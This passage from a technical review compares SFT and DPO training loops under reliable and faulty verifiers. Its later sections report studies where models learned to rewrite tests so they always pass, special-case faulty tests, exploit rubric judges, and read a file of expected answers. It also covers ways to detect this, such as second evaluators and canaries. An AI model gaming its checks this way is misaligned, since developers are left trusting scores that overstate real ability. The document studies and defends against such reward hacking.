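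The SFT and DPO losses were bound to give similar results on this task. Let Δ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. With only two labels, the probability of the correct one is σ(Δ), so the SFT loss is −log σ(Δ). Feng and Yang's DPO loss has no reference model, so it is −log σ(β · Δ), which differs only in that β scales Δ. On a task with millions of possible answers, lowering the probability of one wrong answer doesn't necessarily raise the probability of a right one, so the methods can diverge.

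The study also tested both methods on continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, where DPO barely improved on SFT. Adding more rejected continuations for the same 65 poems, which raised the number of pairs from 65 to 325, removed that small gain. In a loop, this is a reason to add prompts before making more pairs from each one.

The runs used a single seed and no verifier loop, so the relative effect sizes matter more than the exact numbers. Many small-model loops use LoRA to save memory. A developer who can run full fine-tuning should probably test it before comparing SFT with DPO.

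### Less varied answers

Answers became less varied as accuracy rose in all three of the loops that Wu and colleagues compared. They sampled 50 answers per problem from each round's Mistral 7B and measured variety in three ways: the share of word sequences that were unique, how much the answers differed in meaning according to a separate language model, and the share of distinct equations in maths solutions. All three measures fell over the rounds, for both right and wrong answers. DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than SFT did.

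Some loss of variety is expected as a model improves, because it makes fewer kinds of mistakes. Losing variety among correct answers is the greater concern. As the answers become more alike, each round has less to select from, which may be one reason gains stop after four or five rounds. Raising the sampling temperature, as Tu and colleagues did in their DPO loop, can delay this, but it doesn't bring back methods the model has almost stopped using.

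### Transfer and forgetting

Training on one task can also affect performance on others. Wu and colleagues took the Mistral models trained on grade-school problems from GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems from MATH. Accuracy on the algebra problems fell over the rounds with SFT and with the alternating loop, but rose with DPO.

DPO's benefits went disproportionately to problems that were already easier. The researchers measured the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest, and found that it widened under all three loops. They conclude that DPO improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but the measure doesn't quite establish that, because it can rise without any loss on hard problems. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and stays at 4% on the hardest, the relative gap widens from 0.90 to 0.92.

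Model size may matter. When the alternating loop was run on Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems, which did not happen with the 7-billion-parameter model.

Zhong and colleagues also found that DPO usually transferred better than SFT to harder tests in the same field. However, their standard DPO loop transferred poorly to a different field. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and tested it on MedQA after each round, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 48.4% and then 41.3%. Part of this drop could be due to format, because GSM8K answers are numbers and MedQA is multiple choice. With the HSIR data, the same loss function and number of rounds left accuracy steady at about 53.5%, so DPO does not always cause this kind of forgetting.

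For SFT, how recently the model wrote its training samples seems to matter. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured how much their performance fell on others, including maths and refusing unsafe requests. In one version of SFT, the model trained on correct answers it had written before training began. This version could match GRPO's gain on the target task only by losing much more on the other tasks. A lower learning rate reduced those losses, but then SFT failed to match GRPO even after ten passes through the data.

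The researchers explain this by the direction of the KL divergence. SFT penalises a model for giving low probability to any answer in the training data, so the model quickly spreads probability to cover all of them. Reinforcement learning penalises a model for producing answers that score badly, and doesn't act on answers it isn't currently producing. The researchers illustrated this with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When training had reached 90% overlap with the new task, SFT had lost 12 percentage points of overlap with the old knowledge, while reinforcement learning had lost almost none. With a single bell curve for both, reinforcement learning lost more than SFT, so the result depends on the model being able to keep old and new behaviour separate.

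When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, models still forgot about as little in most cases, which suggests that fresh samples are the main protection against forgetting. Models trained with SFT also forgot substantially less when they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A loop of verified SFT does almost exactly this, so repeated rounds can improve a model's accuracy and protect its other skills, as long as each round is short.

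### New ability or greater reliability

A model that answers more test problems correctly may have learned to solve new kinds of problems, or become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. To test this, Wu and colleagues collected the problems that a later model got right and the first-round model got wrong when each model gave one answer at temperature 0. They then gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each of those problems. It solved nearly all of them at least once, which suggests that the loops had mostly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already produce.

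The test is a little too easy to pass. On a five-option question, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once in 64 attempts almost every time, so the CommonsenseQA results don't measure ability. Some passes on the maths problems may also have come from faulty reasoning, but guessing is unlikely to explain near-complete success on problems with numerical answers.

Later work on reinforcement learning mostly supports this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several 2025 studies in which untrained models caught up with their trained versions once both had enough attempts, and describes whether training adds new abilities as still an open question. In Chaudhry's October 2026 comparison, pass@64 did not improve either, going from 98.0% before training to between 95.7% and 96.7% after GRPO. However, starting at 98% leaves almost no room for new ability to show, so harder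 problems would make a better test.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training tends to stop at this boundary. The problems that most need a new approach are those the model never solves, so they provide no rewards for reinforcement learning and no training data for SFT or DPO. The paper argues that ordering problems by difficulty, called a curriculum, can push the boundary outward. In an early example from *STaR*, GPT-J learned to add longer numbers after it had mastered shorter ones.

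Training data from a stronger model can also extend what a small model can do. On 180 held-out problems, the 4-billion-parameter model trained by Ganguly and colleagues solved 94.8% within four attempts, while the untrained model solved 91.1% within sixteen. That gap might close with more attempts, but the trained model also used less than a sixth as much text.

The distinction matters less to most users than to researchers. A user usually wants one answer, so a model that is right nine times in ten is far more useful than one that is right three times in ten, even if both would eventually succeed given enough attempts. The distinction matters more to the developer of a loop, because if further rounds only improve reliability, they can't make up for a starting model that never solves the hard problems. The developer will then need easier intermediate problems, hints or a stronger teacher.

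### An experiment that would settle the question

No comparison so far isolates the effect of the loss over many rounds. Wu and colleagues used plain DPO with different training settings, Zhong and colleagues restarted one loop but not the other, and Ganguly and colleagues ran only one pass. A decisive experiment would start four loops from the same checkpoint: verified SFT with a cap on answers per prompt, plain DPO, DPO with an SFT term, and alternating SFT and DPO. Each would run for at least six rounds, since gains often level off after four or five.

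All four loops would use the same prompts and answer key, and in each round would draw the same number of new samples from their own latest model. Either all would continue training from the previous round's weights, or all would restart from the original ones. Each would get the same training compute and the same number of trial runs to find good settings. A fifth loop, trained on randomly chosen answers, would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

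The tasks would need starting accuracies ranging from about 5% to 80%, and the researchers would write down the coverage rule in advance as a prediction. Testing models of about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters would show whether the answer changes with size. After every round, the researchers would measure accuracy with one attempt, pass@k for k up to a few hundred, the variety of correct answers, and performance on unrelated tasks. They would use a separate set of problems to choose the best round.

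The test sets would have to be large. If two models each answer about half the problems correctly, the standard error of the difference between them can be as high as 3.2 points with 500 problems and 1 point with 5,000. Testing both models on the same problems reduces this error, but many of the differences reported so far are under 2 points, and training seeds add variation. Five seeds per loop would be a reasonable minimum. Wu and colleagues used about 2,000 A100 GPU-hours for their whole study, so repeating a grid that size with five seeds would take about 10,000. That is expensive for a university group but small for the companies that train these models.

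## Which method is more easily misled by a faulty verifier

SFT and DPO perform similarly when answers are checked against a nearly perfect answer key. Their results could differ more with a verifier that often makes mistakes, because SFT trains only on the answers the verifier accepted, while DPO also trains on the ones it rejected.

### How each error reaches the model

When the verifier accepts a wrong answer (a false positive), SFT trains on it as a target, and DPO uses it as the chosen answer in a pair. When the verifier rejects a correct answer (a false negative), SFT only loses a training example, but DPO may use the answer as the rejected one in a pair and make it less likely.

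Suppose a model answers 30% of the time correctly, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are right, and the verifier accepts 270 of them. It also accepts 70 of the 700 wrong answers. SFT therefore trains on 340 answers, of which 70, or 20.6%, are wrong. For DPO, a script pairs a random accepted answer with a random rejected one:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs |
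|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 75.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19.7% |
| Right | Right | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9% |

By this count, the two datasets are about equally corrupted. Fewer than 1 in 100 pairs is reversed, so DPO rarely trains the model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

The mix changes with the true success rate, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

| True success rate | Wrong SFT targets | Correctly ordered pairs | Two wrong | Two right | Reversed |
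|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 49.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 20.6% | 75.8% | 19.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 49.4% | 0.6% | 49.4% | 0.6% |

On hard prompts, false positives corrupt half the data for both SFT and DPO. On easy prompts, the SFT data is almost clean, but half of the answers that DPO treats as failures are correct. False negatives have little effect on DPO early in a loop and a larger effect as the model improves.

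A preference pair may still do little harm when both answers are correct. If the verifier accepts "3 hours" and rejects "180 minutes", DPO mostly teaches the model to answer in hours. The risk is greater when the verifier rejects a valid method, because the model may stop using it.

Experiments that inject verifier errors suggest that false positives lower scores more than false negatives do. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks with a clean verifier. Adding false negatives at a rate of 10% lowered this to 47.8%, and adding false positives at the same rate lowered it to 46.8%. Like DPO, GRPO makes rejected answers less likely, so these small drops suggest that DPO may also tolerate some verifier errors. But GRPO keeps drawing new samples, while DPO may train several times on the same mislabelled pair.

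### What a pair of two wrong answers teaches

When both answers in a preference pair are wrong, the pair can teach the model the verifier's bias. Suppose a language model acting as judge tends to accept solutions ending with "I have checked every step". Given two wrong solutions, it accepts the one with that sentence. DPO trains on the difference between the two solutions, and since neither is correct, that difference is whatever swayed the judge. SFT on the accepted solution would also make the sentence more likely, but only along with everything else in the solution, and it wouldn't directly make solutions without the sentence less likely.

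Random errors in such pairs largely cancel, as they do in reinforcement learning. But if the judge favours the same sentence every time, about a fifth of the pairs in the 30% example push the model in the same direction. DPO's loss has no finite minimum when the labels are consistent, so this push continues throughout training, though it weakens. Exact SFT would instead keep the ratio of wrongly accepted answers to right ones fixed.

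Some of these pairs are useful, such as one that trains the model to prefer a program that fails only on an untested empty list over one that crashes on every input. How harmful the pairs are depends on whether the verifier tends to mistakenly favour answers that are nearly right or answers that merely look right.

### DPO with an unreliable judge

The best-known evidence that DPO is more easily misled than SFT comes from Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They fine-tuned a small model on correct solutions, had it answer new prompts, and used SFT to train a larger model on those often faulty answers. They then trained another copy of the small model to pick the better of two answers, and used its choices between pairs of the larger model's answers for DPO.

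In two of the four settings, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model supervised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on grade-school maths and on following instructions safely. The other two settings used Llama 3 70B as the larger model, on maths and on database queries.

After SFT, the larger model was more accurate than its supervisor in all four settings, but much less accurate than after SFT on correct solutions. Several rounds of DPO then improved it little and sometimes made it worse. When the researchers replaced the small judge on the maths task with one that always picked the better answer, DPO did improve the same starting model.

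Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation. A low β lets the model move further from its starting point. This gave the best results when the comparisons were correct, but it made the model worse when they came from the small judge, and only a narrow range of high values then helped at all. But a high β keeps the model close to its starting point, and this model needed large changes to unlearn the mistakes it had learned from its supervisor.

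This contrast is a little unfair to DPO, because SFT started from a base model that hadn't yet learned the answer format and had plenty of room to improve, while DPO had to improve on the SFT-trained model. The researchers' alternative, iterative label refinement, allows a better comparison because it uses the same kind of judge but retrains with SFT.

1. Split the SFT dataset into two halves and train a separate model on each.
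2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the judge prefers the new one. Replace at most 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the choices the judge is most confident about.
5. Retrain the original base model on the whole updated dataset.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat mistakes it memorised in training, so its answers to unseen prompts are more likely to improve on the old ones. Ye and colleagues say the dataset will improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. That holds if the new answers are at least as accurate on average as the old ones. If the new answers are less accurate, the judge has to be accurate enough to make up the difference.

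Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings. Replacing answers without consulting the judge made the model worse, so even an unreliable judge helped. Label refinement also changed the model more than DPO did, as measured by KL divergence from the starting model, so smaller changes do not explain its advantage.

Label refinement may not have won mainly because of its loss, however. It keeps at least 85% of the old dataset each round, which limits the damage from one bad round of verdicts, while a verified SFT loop can train on a completely new set of accepted answers. Label refinement also restarts from the base model, so errors can't build up in the weights. A DPO loop with similar safeguards might have done better than the one tested.

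The researchers repeated the comparison with people who had one to two minutes to write an answer and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. With 1,000 everyday instructions and Llama 3 70B, label refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds. DPO also helped this time. With a low β, it improved the model quickly at first and then stopped helping. The researchers think the comparisons were still fairly easy under time pressure, which would mean the people were much more reliable judges than the small model.

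### Over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* had already documented this pattern in 2024. The researchers used human preferences to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

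As the models moved further from the reference, their win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest at a given β and began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest over-optimised less. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, by contrast, the size of the language model made almost no difference. A developer who uses DPO on a model of about a billion parameters should therefore expect to stop training early. Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs a model ranked correctly was a good guide to when to stop.

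IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation. Its loss is the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so the loss rises when the margin grows past the target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

The study also identifies a weakness in DPO that SFT doesn't share. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model makes A and B equally likely. The data contains two contradictory pairs, one with A preferred to B and the other with B preferred to A. DPO's loss is then at its minimum whenever A and B remain equally likely, even if the model gives nearly all the probability to C, which appears nowhere in the data. SFT on A and B has only one solution, which gives each half the probability.

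A verifier that scores similar answers inconsistently can produce contradictions like this one. Frequent sampling limits the problem, because once the model starts to write C, the next round will include it and the verifier will score it. The 2024 experiments lacked this correction because they used a fixed dataset.

### A verifier that helps on one test and harms on another

Results from June 2026 suggest that a verifier can work well on one task and be harmful on another. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) used DPO to train a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Such models answer questions about images, so the numbers may not carry over to text. The model wrote four answers to each question, and a frozen verifier scored each one by answering up to six yes/no questions about it. The best and worst answers became a preference pair if their scores were far enough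 apart.

Lin tested four verifiers, ranging from 3 to 8 billion parameters, on MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, and MMMU, which covers many academic subjects.

| Verifier | Its accuracy on MathVista | Change in trained model | Its accuracy on MMMU | Change in trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 55.5% | +5.5 points | 23.3% | −10.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 65.5% | +9.2 points | 19.2% | −7.9 points |
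| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.0% | – | 8.7% | −5.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 66.0% | +8.6 points | 8.0% | −3.4 points |

On MMMU, training made the model worse with every verifier, even though the DPO loss fell steadily in every run. A developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, dropped by 4.3 to 6.8 points.

The most accurate verifier on MMMU did the most damage. Lin suggests that its errors were confident and consistently in one direction, while the near-random errors of the 8-billion-parameter verifier mostly cancelled out. This explanation would fit the argument about pairs of two wrong answers, but the evidence for it is weak because the second model doesn't show the same ordering and most of the results come from two seeds and 150 questions.

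The accuracy figures also fit the explanation poorly. Lin describes verifier accuracy as the share of pass/fail verdicts that match the official scoring, and random verdicts would match about half the time. A verifier that accepted nearly everything would match only as often as the answers were right. The untrained model scored 17.9%, so the verifier may have been closer to accepting everything than to judging at random. That starting score is suspicious because guessing should do better on four-option questions, which make up most of MMMU. The scoring script probably could not read many of the answers, and part of the drop in score may have come from formatting that got even worse.

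Another version of the paper comes closer to comparing SFT with DPO. It used two stronger commercial verifiers and, among other models, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. With the better verifier, only 41% of the chosen answers in the MMMU pairs were correct, and 12% of the pairs were reversed, far more than in the worked example. A filter called AAG, which kept only pairs where the verifier was confident in the chosen answer, raised the share of correct chosen answers to 64% and cut reversed pairs to 4.6%.

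| Training | Accuracy on held-out MMMU questions |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4% |
| DPO on all pairs | 50.5% |
| DPO on all pairs, with correct labels | 51.2% |
| SFT on chosen answers from filtered pairs | 53.1% |
| DPO on filtered pairs | 54.0% |
| DPO on filtered pairs, with correct labels | 54.8% |

DPO did slightly better than SFT on data from the same flawed verifier, which counts against the view that DPO is always more fragile. However, the difference was only about two of the 200 held-out questions. The results also don't include SFT on the unfiltered answers, 59% of which were wrong, and the two methods would be most likely to differ there.

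Correcting the labels on all the pairs did not lift the model above its starting point, so the verifier's mistakes can't fully explain why unfiltered DPO failed. Part of the problem was that what the model learned from the training questions didn't transfer to new ones. In a repeat on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, DPO on all pairs raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the questions used in training and lowered it by 1.2 points on held-out ones.

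### When only the failures can be trusted

Unit tests and many other checks can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Training on answers that pass them is therefore risky, and failures are a more reliable signal.

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how one-sided such checks are, using answers from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. On three sets of programming problems, every program that failed the public tests was wrong, but so were 20 to 67% of those that passed. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, a checker tested only the format and basic constraints, and about three quarters of the answers it accepted were wrong. When the models looked for errors in their own solutions to olympiad problems, 96 to 97% of the solutions they rejected were wrong, as were about 45% of those they accepted.

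Their method, NOPO, never makes a passing answer more likely directly. For each failing answer, let Δ be the log of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is

(2/β) · log[1 + exp(β · Δ)].

Apart from the constant 2/β, this is the DPO loss with the chosen answer's term removed. The push against a failing answer is proportional to 2σ(β · Δ), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. At β = 0.1, it falls to 0.24 once the answer's log-probability has dropped by 20.

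Lowering the probability of failed answers doesn't determine which other answers become more likely. NOPO multiplies the loss for each prompt by the share of its samples that passed. The weight is 0.25 if four of 16 samples pass, and zero if none do, because the model has then produced no plausible alternative to its failures. The passing samples affect the strength of the update, but the model never trains on their text.

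NOPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average pass@16 across five benchmarks from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO. The results are more mixed across different numbers of attempts, as shown by these figures for CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

| Training of Qwen3 4B | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
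| GRPO | 37.2% | 40.7% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 40.6% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

A user who wants one answer would be much better off with GRPO. About 21% of the accepted programs in this test were wrong, almost the same share as in the worked example, but training on the accepted programs still raised pass@1 by 12 points. NOPO matched GRPO at four attempts and was far ahead at 512, where it also beat the untrained model by 16 points. Most methods in earlier comparisons did not raise pass@k at large k, so this is unusual evidence that training on failures can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

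GRPO's gains also did not carry over to other programming benchmarks. On three of them, pass@16 averaged 23.3% for the model trained on CodeContests with GRPO, 29.5% for the one trained on it with NOPO, and 23.7% for the untrained model. The GRPO model may have learned habits that suited the CodeContests tests.

NOPO needs a verifier that catches a good share of the failures. The public tests caught 82 to 91% of wrong programs, but the models caught only 9 to 13% of their own wrong olympiad solutions. On the olympiad problems, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better with GRPO than with NOPO. Xu and colleagues did not test verified SFT or DPO. Verified SFT would train only on the passes, which are unreliable with this verifier. DPO would combine those passes with the failures, which are trustworthy, much as GRPO does.

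### Exploitation learned through SFT

SFT can have problems that appear only later, despite its reputation for stability. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One file contains the problem and another contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test to always pass. A separate calculation, which is never used in training, checks whether the model really solved the problem.

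OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were exploits. After SFT on this data, the models almost never cheated. But when the researchers then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO, using the same exploitable test as the reward, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B began to cheat within 100 steps. Their cheating rates peaked at 80 to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Both models had improved honestly under the same reinforcement learning without SFT beforehand.

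The effect varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B stayed below 20%. Smaller models seemed to need more examples. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues trained three models with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 solutions each and varied only the share of exploits. At 10 or 20%, all three started cheating sooner than at 5%, and two cheated more in the end. The third, Llama 3.2 3B, reached about 80% at every level.

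SFT also seems to have taught a particular exploit. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model almost always rewrote the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target. These results fit the theory that SFT roughly preserves the share of wrongly accepted answers, while a method that keeps optimising against the same verifier can increase that share. A developer who runs SFT and then DPO could face the same problem, although this study used GRPO for the second stage.

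SFT can also do immediate harm when exploits are common in the data. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used prompts with a loophole that let a model get the right answer without solving the problem. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a random selection of the passing answers lowered true accuracy from 19.6% to 15.9%. Selecting the answers with an existing detection method did no better, at 15.4%, even though 71% of the answers it kept passed a test for genuine reasoning.

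Even perfect verdicts on final answers may not keep a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for that one. The prompt encouraged the model to pass at any cost, and the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers then kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 146 without that encouragement in the prompt.

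The trained model cheated more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompt, cheating fell. The reasoning before each solution probably explains the difference. In half of the honest solutions, the reasoning mentioned the tests, and in 32% it included an intention to pass them. Without the instruction in the prompt, SFT taught the model to reason this way unprompted. Training GPT-4o on the same data also increased cheating. GPT-4.1, which had cheated often before training, cheated less afterwards, but still more than when it was trained with the instruction.

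Azarbal and colleagues say this is almost certainly not why leading models exploit their tests today. An ordinary loop uses the same prompt for sampling and training, but STaR and PACE both remove a hint from the prompt before training. A check on the final answer wouldn't reveal whether the hint had shaped the reasoning. DPO might be less affected if both answers in a pair came from the same altered prompt, because reasoning habits they share would tend to cancel, but nobody has tested this.

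### Which errors favour which method

A verifier that rejects many right answers but accepts few wrong ones favours SFT. The rule-based maths checkers in Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, accepted almost no wrong answers but recognised only 86% of right ones. If 90% of a model's answers were right, such a checker would wrongly reject 12.6% of all answers and correctly reject 10%. More than half of DPO's rejected answers would then be right, while the SFT data would contain almost no wrong answers. If only 30% of the model's answers were right, only about 6% of the rejected answers would be right, and these errors would do DPO little harm.

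Incomplete unit tests have the opposite fault of accepting wrong programs, and neither method handles this well. Both make the model more likely to produce those programs, and DPO may also amplify whatever they have in common. NOPO is a better fit if the user can sample several answers and has a way to choose among them later. If the user needs one good answer, the GRPO results suggest that training on passing programs is still worthwhile when about four in five of them are correct.

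The strongest reason to avoid plain DPO is a judge that often passes wrong answers and fails correct ones. Ye and colleagues' results favour using such a judge to make limited changes to an SFT dataset, while Lin's suggest that strict filtering can make DPO usable again. Rao and colleagues argue that extra samples bring in hard problems whose passes are less reliable, so drawing fewer samples per problem may also help.

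No study has run a verified SFT loop and a DPO loop against the same flawed verifier and compared their true accuracy at equal KL divergence. Without that control, a method can look robust only because its settings moved the model less. That explanation is unlikely for label refinement, which beat DPO despite moving the model further, but label refinement differs from an ordinary verified SFT loop in several other ways. The evidence therefore supports caution with DPO when a verifier repeatedly makes the same mistakes, but it doesn't show how much safer SFT would be.

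## How to detect and limit exploitation of the verifier

Not knowing which method is safer matters less if developers can notice exploitation early and stop it. Moya and colleagues' experiment showed that developers can't detect exploitation from the verifier's score or the training records, so they need information about quality that the loop never trains on.

### Scoring each round with a second evaluator

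A second evaluator scores each round's model but never selects training data. It scores only a few hundred answers per round, so it can be slow and expensive. It suits SFT and DPO loops equally because it needs only the model's answers.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model served as the verifier, deciding which criteria an answer met. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in both fields. The panel scored checkpoints but was not used in training.

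Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by rubric weight, that all three panel members reject. If the verifier newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and all three members reject 80 of them, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits isolates what training has just changed, and requiring unanimous rejection makes the estimate conservative.

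| Verifier used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. The score given by the weak verifier kept rising almost to the last checkpoint, so a developer who relied on it would have kept a worse model. Each setting had only one training run, but 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern with the weak verifier.

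The strong verifier reduced exploitation because it made about a seventh as many of these errors, though they were of the same kinds. In 36% of the 53,447 wrong credits, the verifier gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of a specific claim.

A better verifier also can't penalise faults the rubric leaves out. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or avoiding a fault. After medical training with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but wordier, less relevant and less accurate. A second evaluator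 therefore needs its own criteria. For a coding loop, these could be tests written by someone who hasn't seen the original tests.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a script compares the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The check needs written criteria, and nobody has tried it on SFT or DPO loops. It also seems unlikely to reveal faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

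### Reading answers by hand

A second language model may share the first one's biases, so a developer should also read some answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score from a judge. The judge compared the agent's reasons for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's. It favoured certain keywords, and the loop added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. Anyone reading a few explanations would have seen the stock passage. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases.

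That loop changed a prompt, but SFT and DPO could both train the same behavior into a model's weights, and DPO would probably do so faster.

Audits also catch faults in the software around the verifier. In another of Wahi's loops, a rewrite deleted a judge's entire scoring rubric, and the judge stopped giving readable scores. The evaluation script silently replaced each missing score with 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore kept the broken prompt until a person noticed.

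A canary is a test case that no legitimate answer can pass. Wahi discovered the value of canaries by accident, when agents passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, including one whose expected answer was wrong. The agents had found a file containing the answers, and they scored 68.1% without access to it. Canaries work with either supervised or preference-based training, as long as the developer never trains on them. The false answer must be hard to guess, unlike the "0" in Rao and colleagues' corrupted answer key.

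### Telling a real gain from a lucky score

When a developer picks the round with the highest score, that score can overstate the model's performance even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Every test score is partly luck, and the highest of several scores is the most likely to have been lucky. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured exploitation of the verifier in loops where a model rewrites its own instructions while its weights stay fixed. In each of 20 generations, the model wrote four new versions of the instructions and scored them on the same set of questions. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one.

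Suppose all four versions are exactly as good as the current one, and each changes the verdict on 10% of questions. The standard error of a measured difference on n questions is √(0.1/n), which is 7.9 points for 16 questions and 2.0 points for 256. The four versions share about half of the variance because the loop compares them all with the same current version. On average, the best of the four will appear about 5.8 points better than the current version with 16 questions and 1.4 points better with 256.

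The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B, starting from instructions that already worked well. TREC tests how well a model sorts questions by type, and Banking77 tests how well it sorts customers' requests to a bank. The real gain is the change in accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

| Questions used for selection | TREC, reported gain | TREC, real gain | Banking77, reported gain | Banking77, real gain |
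|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

These are averages over four runs, and four further runs also showed much larger overestimates with 16 questions. Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a change did not help. In a larger set of experiments with older models, a standard significance test reduced the real improvement on TREC by 7 to 12 points because it rejected useful changes along with useless ones. Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

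The same statistics apply to choosing checkpoints in an SFT or DPO loop. If 30 equally good checkpoints each solved about half of 500 test problems and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would look about 4.6 points better than it is. Checkpoints from one run share many of their errors, so the real bias would be smaller. Harmful changes may also be less common in these loops, because the first few rounds of training on verified answers usually help, whereas most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse.

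Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, found further measurement problems in loops that do change weights. They gave Qwen3-8B three rounds of SFT on its own answers, using LoRA, and tested an untrained copy the same way. With one answer per problem at temperature 0, the untrained copy seemed to gain 6 of 200 problems and lose 9 between tests. Most such changes came from how servers batch requests. With 128 answers per problem, only one problem changed.

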